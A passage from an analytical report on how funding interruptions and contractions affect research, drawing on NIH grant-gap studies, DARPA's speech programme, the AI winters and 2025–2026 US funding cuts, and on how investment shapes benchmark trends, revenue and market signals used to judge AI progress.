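| Chance that a staff member has no job in the US | 3 percentage points higher | no change |
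| Earnings of staff who keep working in the US | 20% lower | no change |
| Publications | no detectable change | no detectable change |

Spending fell less than the records suggest, because they cover only NIH money and omit anything the university paid to keep people on. Some of the difference also came from labs that knew their renewal was coming and started to spend it early. But lab heads said universities rarely covered all the salaries, and tax records show that many people left.

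The harm fell mostly on junior staff. Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers were 6.1 percentage points more likely to have no job in the US, while faculty were unaffected. About half of all those pushed out of US jobs had left the country, and most of those pushed out later published less. Gaps of more than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones, as one would expect if most of the harm comes from losing the team, however long the gap lasts.

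Tham found no clear fall in publications, but considers the estimates too imprecise to show whether output suffered, although they fit poorly with a large drop. Publications may hold up because a lab can spend a gap writing up old experiments, or because its university finds enough money to keep the main work going. Publication counts also follow the head of the lab, who usually stays, so they miss the papers that a departed student would have written ten years later, which may be the larger loss.

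The NIH does not delay grants at random, so weaker projects may get their money later. But interrupted and uninterrupted labs had similar trends beforehand, and staff in interrupted labs with a second R01 showed no change. If weak science were the explanation, their careers should have suffered too. The stronger objection is that both studies leave out projects that were never renewed. *National Institutes of Health Funding Gaps for Principal Investigators* covers scientists who held R01 grants in 2011 and follows them to 2021. Among the quarter with the least R01 money at the start, 74% went at least one year without any, and their longest gaps averaged 3.1 years. In the best-funded quarter, 50% had a gap, and the longest gaps averaged 2.4 years. Many presumably had other grants, but these gaps are much longer than those in Tham's work.

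### When a whole field loses its funding

In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Babina, He and colleagues (2023) studied something closer to a contraction. They identified 61 narrow fields in which federal research funding fell by at least 40% in one year and later recovered. They then compared about 1,300 researchers who had relied on this funding with 16,700 in fields that had no large cut. Most of the cuts seem to have come from budget politics, since the money returned and there was no decline beforehand.

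Funding for the average affected field recovered in less than three years, but the researchers' own federal funding stayed about 28% lower, because people who needed a new grant in the bad years had lost staff or moved to other work by then. The researchers published about 15% fewer papers, with the drop mainly in more basic and more cited work. They also became less likely to work at a university.

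Researchers who lost public funding replaced some of it with company grants, so their total funding fell by only 14%. They became about twice as likely to be named on a patent in a given year, but the extra patents attracted few citations. In over 40% of the cases where a private company ended up owning a patent, that company had funded the research. A temporary cut in public funding can therefore move research towards private sponsors for years after the budget recovers.

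The researchers also became about 80% less likely to join a brand-new technology company. That figure is very uncertain, because few people in the sample ever did, and a fall of 13% would also fit the data. The average fall in publications also calls for caution, because it covers only biomedical papers and its year-by-year estimates are much noisier than those for startups and patents. The evidence is stronger for the fall in more basic and more cited papers.

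Tham found no clear fall in papers, while Babina and colleagues found a substantial one. Noise in both sets of estimates may explain part of the difference. The results probably also differ because the labs Tham studied all received the money they had been promised, a few months late, whereas many researchers in Babina's study never regained their old level of funding. A delay mainly harms the staff, but a lasting loss also changes the research.

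### How far the results apply to AI

AI researchers would probably find new jobs much faster than biologists, so a funding gap would cause less unemployment among them and a smaller loss of earnings, if any. But the project might lose them within weeks. Startup employees also own shares, which may persuade them to wait through a gap, or to leave sooner if the valuation collapses.

The balance of costs differs too. Salaries take most of an R01 lab's budget, while compute can cost an AI group more than its staff. Once a group has money again, it can rent chips if they are available, but it cannot as readily get back the people who knew how to use them for an unusual method.

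The protection offered by a second grant should apply to AI more directly, because it depends simply on who can pay next month's wages. An academic group with one company sponsor or a startup between funding rounds resembles a lab with a single R01 grant. Anthropic has far larger cash reserves than any university lab, but each of its research teams still depends on one management, which can stop funding a project even in the middle of a boom.

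The NIH studies may understate the harm to startups in a downturn because they cover funding that was only delayed. Private investors who stop funding novel startups may not come back, and a startup that misses its second round usually closes. The NIH findings are therefore a reasonable lower bound on the harm to these companies.

### Speech recognition after 1976

AI has its own history of interrupted programmes. From the 1960s to the 1990s, most of the money for American AI research came from DARPA, the US Defense Department's advanced research agency. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) describes how one DARPA programme, Speech Understanding Research, ended. In 1971 Lawrence Roberts, who ran DARPA's computing office, committed $3 million a year to it for five years and planned to continue for another five. He had wanted a system that understood 10,000 words from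 any speaker, but his advisers persuaded him to aim for 1,000 words spoken by a few people in a quiet room.

By the end of DARPA's speech recognition programme, Carnegie Mellon University's HARPY system had come close to the targets and may have beaten them. But nobody had settled in advance exactly how to test the systems, so researchers and DARPA's managers disagreed about whether the programme had succeeded. DARPA ended it without funding the second phase, and did not support speech recognition on a large scale again until 1984.

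The field kept some of its knowledge and expertise through those eight years. Marvin Denicoff, an official at the Office of Naval Research, persuaded DARPA to pay for a review that visited every group and recorded what had worked and what had failed. Companies also hired some of the researchers. James and Janet Baker, who had developed a statistical method at Carnegie Mellon during the programme, joined IBM in 1975, where another group under Frederick Jelinek was working on statistical models of speech.

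The Bakers' careers show how fragile this kind of survival is. They left IBM in 1979 because it seemed slow to turn its speech recognition research into products, and joined a subsidiary of the oil company Exxon. Exxon gave up on speech recognition less than three years later. With few other options, they founded Dragon Systems in 1982, and DARPA contracts helped support it from 1986. In 1997 Dragon released a program that could take dictation at normal speed with a vocabulary of 23,000 words.

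DARPA's decision probably did not delay speech recognition by eight years, because computers were still too slow. At IBM, the Bakers' program needed about an hour on a large computer to decode one sentence. To keep up with a speaker, a computer would have had to decode a five-second sentence about 700 times faster. At one doubling in speed every two years, that improvement would take 19 years, from the late 1970s to the late 1990s. Better methods must also have helped, since Dragon's program ran on a desktop computer and recognized far more words. But a second phase of DARPA's programme would almost certainly not have put a dictation program on sale in 1981.

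More money in those years might have paid for other approaches. When DARPA resumed funding, it held yearly tests on standard tasks, which ended the arguments over results and quickly spread the best techniques. The National Research Council notes that the tests may also have narrowed the range of methods that researchers tried. When funding resumes with stricter measures of success, ideas that perform poorly at first may be less likely to get support.

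### The AI winters

Histories of AI usually describe two "winters," when funding and enthusiasm fell, the first in the 1970s. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical survey of the field for Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university research. He thought AI's successes came mostly from older disciplines, and he was especially critical of robotics. The council then cut its AI funding severely, according to *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016).

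In the US, DARPA's funding for AI at its three main universities hardly fell, but a 1969 law limited the military to funding research with a direct military use, and managers wanted more reports and more visible results. Britain's Lighthill report prompted the Defense Department to set up its own review. DARPA then moved money out of robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute because it had committed heavily to it. Saul Amarel, a computer scientist, said the Lighthill report had no effect in the US, so historians may overstate its influence.

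Much of the change in American funding was in its terms rather than its amount. A group can keep its staff and still lose a line of research if it must show a military application every year.

The second AI winter followed a boom. In 1983 DARPA announced the Strategic Computing Program, which was to spend $1 billion over ten years on computing and AI, including a self-driving vehicle and an assistant for pilots.

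| | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All federal AI research | 105.6 | 157.1 | 252 | 257 | 274 |
| DARPA's basic AI research | 21.6 | 34.1 | 41 | 44 | 36 |

Total funding more than doubled in two years and then nearly stopped growing. DARPA's spending on basic AI research fell by 18% in 1988, though it remained well above its 1984 level. Contractors were missing their targets. Expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, proved hard to maintain because a small change in the subject could make them useless. Startups had built expensive computers designed for AI, but cheaper general-purpose machines destroyed their market. High-performance computing then shifted its emphasis from AI to problems such as weather modelling. The DARPA budget line that included basic AI research fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996.

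In the AI winter of the 1980s, disappointment came first and the fall in funding followed. But the boom had raised expectations. DARPA had promised working military systems within a few years, which made ordinary research difficulties look like failure. The computer scientist James Hendler, whose account appears in *NLP Meets the World* (2025), gives three causes for the winter: government funding had fallen in the 1970s, people had stopped recognising AI's successes, and computers had become so cheap that they upset the established order in research. Only the first concerns funding, and it came about a decade before the winter.

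### Was money the cause?

Computer scientists largely abandoned neural networks, the basis of today's AI models, by the end of the 1960s because the networks had run into the limits of the computers of the day. Neural networks are often cited as a good idea that lost its funding, but researchers left before Lighthill wrote his report and before DARPA's changes had much effect. Funders' preference for rival methods can't explain why they left, though it may have kept them away later.

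A new generation of researchers from several disciplines revived neural networks in the 1980s. Because they worked in different departments, no single funder could end the field by withdrawing its support. Later history suggests that a little money can keep an idea alive. From 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research supported a small programme on neural networks under Geoffrey Hinton, and when powerful graphics chips and large datasets became available, its members already knew what to try. Similarly, grants from several programmes at the US National Science Foundation (NSF) supported Andrew Barto, who shared the Turing Award in 2025 for his work on reinforcement learning, according to *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (2025).

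These stories are easy to overvalue because historians write about the neglected ideas that eventually worked. A fair test would also count the small programmes that went on for decades and produced nothing.

Cyc kept its support but never reached its goal. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started the project in 1984 at a research consortium in Texas, and it became a separate company, Cycorp, in 1994. Its staff tried to give computers common sense by hand-writing everyday knowledge as millions of logical statements. Lenat led the project until he died in 2023. It found some commercial and government uses, but it never became the general foundation for machine intelligence that he had hoped for. Language models have since acquired a good deal of everyday knowledge by training on ordinary text. Cyc had the long-term support that some advocates ask for, and a continuous team, so a funding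 gap can't explain why it fell short.

Cyc's failure alone does not show that patient funding is a mistake. Funders can't know at the start whether a project will turn out like Cyc or like neural networks, and keeping a few people at work costs much less than rebuilding a field. But Cyc does undermine the argument that a cancelled project would have succeeded if its funding had continued. A funding gap does the most harm when progress depends mainly on skilled people's time. If the project is waiting for faster computers, as speech recognition partly was in 1976, a gap may do little harm as long as a few experts stay in touch with the work.

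### Gaps since 2022

AI safety research suddenly lost funding in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. The FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by the exchange's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had begun making grants earlier that year and supported a good deal of work on AI risk. Its staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. Some recipients also faced the risk that FTX's creditors would reclaim money they had already spent. Other donors offered emergency help.

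FTX's collapse had nothing to do with the quality of the grantees' research, so it comes close to the accidental change in funding that economists need to measure the effects of funding. Comparing researchers who lost FTX money with similar researchers who had other sponsors would show how well the NIH results apply to AI. Without that comparison, the case is better evidence of how much a young field can depend on one donor than of how much research the field lost.

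American public funding offers a larger and more recent example. The Trump administration asked Congress to cut the NIH's 2026 budget by 41%, and Congress refused. But in the 2025 financial year the agency committed its funds about 44 days later than the average for 2021 to 2024, and in the following year, up to early July, it was 42 days behind, according to Texas Public Radio's *These 6 charts show how NIH research funding has been reshaped* (2026). A former NIH official blamed an extra layer of political review, while the administration says its practices serve the agency's goals. A delay that long would put many labs into the interrupted group in Tham's studies, even though the total budget looks untouched.

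The administration also proposed cutting the NSF's budget by more than half. Congress instead approved $8.75 billion, down from about $9 billion a year earlier (*Automation Without Understanding*, 2026). New grants still fell by about a fifth in 2025. According to *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少* (文, 2026), a Chinese report relaying an article in Nature, the NSF was expected to award about 6,100 new grants in the 2026 financial year, 46% below the average for 2021 to 2024 and the fewest in more than 40 years. The NSF had put $1 billion into a central account that its ordinary programmes could not use, most of it reportedly for a programme that supports fields such as advanced materials and AI.

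Another reason is that the NSF now tends to pay for a whole grant upfront instead of in yearly instalments. Suppose an agency has $100 million a year and makes five-year grants of $1 million a year. Paying by instalments, it starts 20 projects every year. If it switches to paying upfront, it still owes $80 million in the first year for older grants, and the remaining $20 million covers only four new ones. By the fifth year it can again start 20 projects, but it will have made 40 fewer grants than it would have by instalments. Researchers who win a grant no longer need to fear next year's budget, but the 40 teams that missed out may have broken up before the numbers recover.

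Research funding is unevenly spread. Median research spending at American computing departments that train doctoral students rose by about 50% between 2020 and 2025, according to Allen and Taufer. By contrast, the NSF's social and behavioural sciences division had awarded about 11% of its usual number of new grants by August 2026, and these were concentrated in AI, cognitive neuroscience and decision-making. Sociology, archaeology and political science had received none. Researchers in those fields who wanted a grant had an obvious reason to add AI to their proposals.

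In 2025 the NSF withdrew two grants from GenderMag, a project that helps software designers find features that work worse for women. The agency had approved the project's latest annual report only a few weeks earlier. Publications on diversity in software engineering, which had been growing for years, then dropped suddenly, according to *Political and Ideological Pressure in Software Engineering Research* (2026). Some researchers switched topics so that they could keep paying their students.

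Other researchers may have changed mainly their wording. *Science under Threat* (2026) examined economics working papers after officials began searching grants for politically sensitive terms. Economists with ties to universities that rely heavily on federal money used fewer of those terms, even in papers with no federal funding, but did not write fewer papers. The decline in those terms was smaller and not statistically significant when the study classified authors by their own university alone. It is harder to tell whether these economists also stopped studying the related topics, because the evidence on that comes from the same list of terms.

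## How funding patterns affect judgements of AI progress

People judge how fast AI is improving from benchmark trends, company revenues, share prices and the labs' own reports. Investment affects all four. A contraction could make progress look slower on all of them within a year or two, even if researchers' ideas were as good as before. Someone who treated these as four separate warnings would be counting one fall in spending four times. A boom can mislead in the same way by pushing all four up.

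### The trends in late 2026

Commentators mostly cite two measures of AI ability. The first is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates it from over a hundred software tasks. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should complete about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours.

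Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to The Information, as relayed in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models did much worse on work that a computer can't check automatically. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

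The second measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table shows some of the models that led or tied for the lead. The score for GPT-6 Astra comes from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and the other scores come from Epoch AI.

| Model | Released | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
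| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 |

Epoch AI finds that the leading score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year. On OpenAI's own version of the index, the rise has been 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

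### What happens to the trend if spending slows

Labs achieved these gains while their compute was growing about fourfold a year, so anyone who extends the trend into the future is also assuming that the spending will keep growing. Suppose the time horizon *H* follows a power law in compute *C*, meaning

*H* = *kC*^*a*,

where *k* and *a* are constants. Each doubling of compute then multiplies the horizon by the same factor. A horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year. If compute grows 4.2 times a year, *a* must be ln 8 / ln 4.2, or about 1.45. If funders become cautious and compute grows only 1.7 times a year, the horizon grows by 1.7^1.45, or about 2.2 times, and doubles about every 11 months.

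The calculation assumes that all other sources of improvement in the horizon, including progress in algorithms, slow down along with compute. That may be too pessimistic. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that developers need around six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. If algorithms kept improving at that rate regardless of spending, the horizon would double every 5.6 months.

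| | Horizon doubles every | Length of task after three years, starting from one working week | Epoch index, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute grows 4.2 times a year | 4 months | 512 weeks | 14 |
| Compute grows 1.7 times, algorithms unaffected | 5.6 months | 89 weeks | 10 |
| Compute grows 1.7 times, algorithms slow in proportion | 11 months | 10 weeks | 5 |

The last column assumes that each tenfold increase in compute, adjusted for better algorithms, adds the same number of points to the index. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, makes the same assumption in its model. Even a large slowdown would be hard to see at first, because the first two rows differ by four points after a year, while Epoch's 90% confidence interval for a single recent model is about six points wide.

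Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that slower compute growth would slow the growth of AI time horizons. They assume that a model's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and that researchers improve efficiency by running experiments that use compute. In the long run, efficiency then grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of experimental compute. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which implies a power law between them. So if compute growth halves, horizon growth halves too. When they also account for research staff, whose numbers might keep growing, horizon growth falls by about 45%.

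Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. On logarithmic scales, a single slope explained 91% of the variation in horizons within the groups they compared, or 95% after an adjustment for training data. The points levelled off a little at the top. They call this evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

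If compute growth slows after about 2028, as OpenAI's own spending projections imply, models would reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay would be seven years. Both delays would be longer if the levelling off in the study's data is real.

That forecast's starting point already looks too slow. A working month is about four working weeks, or two doublings from one week, so at the November 2026 rate models would reach a one-month horizon around the middle of 2027. The predicted slowdown could still happen, but this weakens the claim that horizons simply follow compute. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its index to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's series to October 2024, and there is no sign that compute growth rose by nearly as much.

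Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincided with reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. Post-training had cost so little before then that labs could scale it up very quickly for a while without spending much more in total. They can do that only once, and progress may slow afterwards even if funding doesn't change. If that happens during a market slump, many people will blame the slump.

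In its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expected limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons only "somewhat", because labs would invest more in algorithms to compensate. It also expected AI to automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, roughly their current length. Whitfill and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that compute, not labour, limits algorithmic progress, and their model holds only while that is true.

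### Did money or AI speed up Anthropic?

METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 trying to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It estimated that Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Researchers think greater use of AI in research could account for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). If so, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before without that extra help.

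According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis leaves open how much AI contributed. Their view is plausible because Anthropic's spending on research and development compute had grown roughly fivefold in a year. Naam adds that some of Anthropic's gains came from catching up with its rivals.

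The two explanations overlap, because AI assistance runs on compute that somebody has to pay for. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October 2026, and the heaviest tenth of users at least $23,000. Those are the prices OpenAI charges customers, so its own costs are presumably lower. Still, $2,400 a day is about $600,000 over a working year, comparable to a good salary. A lab that lost funding could protect this spending by cutting something else.

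AI-driven acceleration of research may depend on investment, which matters for forecasts that treat the two as separate. If AI agents were responsible for most of the acceleration, a lab short of money would have to choose between running agents, running experiments and serving customers on the same chips. The acceleration might survive a mild contraction in funding but fade in a severe one, and nobody has published an estimate of how severe it would have to be.

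### Revenue as a sign of ability

Forecasters also use revenue, reasoning that customers pay more for models that can do more. *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), a spring discussion of the AI Futures Project's forecasts, raised the idea of using revenue this way, for example if AI coding tools seemed about to earn more than all software engineers combined. By August the group had built revenue into its model.

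The group wants to predict the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. It fits a curve relating the leading developer's annual revenue *R* to the Epoch index *E*. So far revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points, so

*R* = *R*₀ × 10^((*E* − *E*₀)/15),

where *R*₀ and *E*₀ are today's values. The forecasters then guess how much a company would be earning when it had just built an automated coder. The curve converts that revenue into an index score, and the model gives a date for the score.

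Anthropic's figures roughly fit the rule. Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, scores almost 15 points above Claude Opus 4, from a year earlier, so the rule predicts about tenfold revenue growth. Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold. This is hardly an independent test, because the forecasters presumably used Anthropic's revenue to fit the curve.

Revenue can rise without any gain in ability. Suppose a lab doubles its revenue by moving chips from research to customers who had been waiting for them. The curve of revenue against index score shifts up, and the score at which revenue reaches the chosen level falls by 15 × log₁₀ 2, or 4.5 points. With the index rising 14 points a year, the predicted date comes forward by about four months, although the lab has built nothing new and has less compute for research. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this weakness, along with changes in profit margins.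 It also expects revenue to grow more slowly than Anthropic's recent tenfold a year, and uses 5 to 7 times a year as its median for the current rate.

Startups pay for AI services partly with venture capital, so some of the labs' revenue comes indirectly from investors. If investment contracted, those customers would cut back or close, and the revenue curve would make AI ability appear to be falling behind when only the customers' funding had changed. At the scale of circular financing seen in 2026, this probably affects a minority of the labs' revenue, but no lab publishes the share.

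The AI Futures Project's other two methods extrapolate time horizons and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. All three methods gave similar dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, saw this as some reason for more confidence, though he and his co-authors acknowledged that they might have chosen parameters that suited their existing views. The agreement is also less impressive than it looks, because the methods feed into the same model of compute and software and all extrapolate from years of rapidly growing investment. One of the forecasters mentions that the model's input data dated from December 2025 and that he had since come to expect higher capital spending. The forecasts also apply only if AI develops as fast as technically feasible. They explicitly exclude government slowdowns and presumably exclude funding droughts too.

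### What markets can reveal

Share prices can change for reasons unrelated to AI, because they are estimates, in today's money, of the profits companies will keep. They still have some appeal as a measure of AI progress, since investors lose money when they are wrong. Hanania writes in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* that people who think of AI as a normal technology prefer market indicators to the capability trends that others cite.

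If a company's profits should grow by 5% a year forever, its shares are worth 25 times next year's profit when investors require a 9% return, and 20 times when they require 10%. That one-point rise lowers the share price by 20% with no change in anybody's view of the company. Investors usually require higher returns when interest rates go up, as they did in autumn 2026. AI progress can also lower share prices. If every lab builds an equally good model, customers get most of the benefit and the labs' profits shrink.

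In November 2026, Nvidia's shares slumped for reasons that had little to do with what AI models could do, while METR was reporting faster progress. Investors were also asking whether data centers would ever pay for themselves, so the price contained some information about AI's profitability.

Interest rates should be less sensitive to which companies win. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that investors who expected AI to transform the economy soon would demand high interest rates, whether they expected prosperity or disaster. If people expect to be much richer, they have less reason to save and more reason to borrow now. If they expect to die, they have little reason to save either. A simple version of the standard formula for the real interest rate, the rate after inflation, is

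*r* = *ρ* + *θg* + *p*,

where *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* the growth they expect, *θ* how strongly they want to even out their spending over time, and *p* the yearly risk of extinction. With *ρ* at 1%, *θ* at 1 and growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. Expected growth of 10% would raise it to 11%. A 5% yearly risk of extinction, with ordinary growth, would raise it to 8%.

When Chow and colleagues first made the argument, real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would arrive. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". For example, if AI mostly brings new kinds of goods that nobody can picture yet, people may not spend more today.

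High bond yields in late 2026 don't show that investors had come to expect rapid growth. High oil prices pushed up expected inflation, which raises nominal interest rates without necessarily raising real ones. AI companies were also borrowing hundreds of billions of dollars, and heavy borrowing tends to raise rates whether or not the borrowers' projects succeed. A rise in yields caused by the investment boom could therefore be mistaken for a sign that investors expected rapid growth.

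### Who pays for the tests

Neutral testing would avoid many of these problems, but the companies being tested often pay for the tests, run them or control access to the evidence.

The best-known case of an AI developer funding a benchmark used to test its own models is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. In December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with under 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI then disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and could see most of the problems and solutions, apart from a set held back for checking. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Epoch AI said its contract had prevented an earlier disclosure, admitted that it should have been more open, and reported a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems.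 When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and got about 10%. The lower score does not prove that anyone cheated, because both the model and the test conditions differed from those in December.

The funding made the first FrontierMath result harder to trust, but later gains in mathematics look real. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims a score of 98% on the benchmark's hardest level. Lee reports that, by Epoch AI's own calculations, the model set a record in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. FrontierMath presumably contributes to the mathematics score, so the two results aren't fully independent.

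Chatbot Arena is a public ranking in which visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the site let a small group of providers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score, and Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. In a simulation, a developer who tested ten versions raised its best score by about 100 points. On the scale such rankings usually use, a model with a 100-point lead over another wins 64% of their comparisons. Part of such a gain is luck, because the highest of ten noisy scores is usually well above the average. A company that can afford to train ten versions therefore usually looks better than one that can afford only one version of the same quality. According to *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), models may also overfit to the kinds of question popular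 on the site.

Testing conditions can affect a benchmark score as much as the model does. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, when it ran inside software with features designed for it. It scored 62.7% in the test's neutral software, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. OpenAI announced the higher figure.

Companies also publish measurements of how much of their own research AI can do, which outsiders cannot repeat. OpenAI reports that agents completed 23% of two- to four-hour research tasks alone in March 2026 and 46% in October. For four- to eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs models for users. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved, so the true rise could be larger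 or smaller than reported.

These figures are much lower than the benchmarks suggest. A success rate of nearly half on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of around three hours, whereas METR's tests point to a working week. At 80% success, Naam estimates that the benchmark-based horizon is 33 times longer than the one seen in practice for OpenAI, and 41 times longer for Google. Some of this gap was expected, because METR times generally skilled programmers and a specialist can be up to ten times faster, but that still leaves a gap of three or four times. Naam thinks the messiness of real work explains the rest, and that forecasters should now rely on company data. He has a good case for using company data alongside benchmarks, but a lab decides what to measure and when to publish, and OpenAI has been trying to raise money.

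Anthropic gave outside assessors access to evidence but restricted what they could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on redacted evidence. It also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

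Two weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public, METR published a finding that the company's research had doubled in speed. The finding could have attracted investors, but it also alarmed people who want AI companies to slow down, and nothing suggests that the sale influenced it. METR's independence is easier to question, because an evaluator can depend on a company without taking its money. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports critics' doubts that a nonprofit can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

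### When expectations bring about their own proof

High expectations attract money, the money buys compute, and the compute produces better models, which seem to justify the expectations. Whether this is a problem depends on how strongly progress responds to money.

Suppose investors expect AI to gain *e* points on the Epoch index next year, and the actual gain is 6 + 0.5*e*, because higher expectations bring more funding. If investors expect 16 points, the gain is 14. If they then expect 14, the next gain is 13, and the annual gain eventually settles at 12. If they start by expecting 8, the gains are 10, then 11, and also settle at 12. In this example, initial expectations raise or lower the annual gain for a few years but don't change its long-run level.

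When funding is all or nothing, expectations about AI progress can be self-fulfilling. Suppose lenders will finance new data centers only if they expect models to improve by at least 10 points a year, and models improve by 14 points a year with the data centers and 5 without them. Lenders who expect 14 will finance the data centers and get 14, while lenders who expect 5 won't and will get 5. Both groups will have forecast correctly and will think they judged the technology well, but neither result shows what would have happened under the other belief.

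An expectation is merely circular when the money raises the indicator without improving the models. Investors who push up a lab's valuation and then cite it as a sign that AI is advancing have learned nothing, and the same is true of a chipmaker that invests in its customers and then points to its sales. One way to identify circular evidence is to ask whether it could have turned out badly. A lab that has raised billions can still fail a test it has never seen, but its valuation can't easily differ from the one its investors have just agreed to pay.

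The AI boom contains both kinds. Compute does improve models, as comparisons within the Llama and Qwen families show, so much of the loop is not circular. It is harder to say whether the all-or-nothing version applies. It fits a startup that needs a second funding round, and perhaps OpenAI, which still depends on new outside money. It fits Alphabet or Microsoft less well, because they can pay for a smaller building programme from their profits even if lenders lose interest. A complete collapse like the one in the example is therefore unlikely for the field as a whole.

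### Two ways to misread the trend

People who think AI really is improving quickly can point to tests that investors didn't set. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in December 2025 that models completed about half of its apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, up from around a tenth in early 2024. When the nonprofit behind ARC-AGI-3 ran GPT-6 Astra in its neutral software, the model scored 62.7% on puzzles designed to be unfamiliar, which is hard to explain by marketing. To check its own measure, METR retested 14 models in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), using more tasks and software that the UK institute had built. The new estimates generally fell within the old margins of error.

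Those tests counter the claim that the gains are an illusion, but they don't show that the gains would have happened without the money, since someone funded the training of every model on the list.

Forecasters have also tended to underestimate AI progress. METR's 2025 paper extended the trend of the time and put a one-month horizon in late 2029, almost five years after OpenAI's o1 and at least two years later than the current trend suggests. A METR researcher made predictions for 2026 on 14 January and a month later thought them much too conservative, according to Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic. The main exception is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. The group now thinks progress is 70% to 90% as fast as in the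 scenario, though it brought its forecasts forward again after METR's report, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

This record is a good reason not to dismiss forecasts of fast progress, but it comes from years in which investment kept growing. Some forecasters may have underestimated the models because they underestimated the spending. If so, the same habit of extending recent trends would make them expect too much when investment shrinks. In the worked example, someone who assumed the horizon would keep doubling every four months would expect 512-week tasks after three years but might see only 10-week ones.

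A bust in AI investment doesn't prove that the technology has failed. A lender may refuse to finance another data center only because it already has too many loans to one industry. After an AI winter, it was easy to mistake an idea that nobody was paying to test for one that had failed. Existing models don't get worse when share prices fall, but a contraction delays better ones and may make the existing ones more expensive to use if companies stop selling them at a loss.

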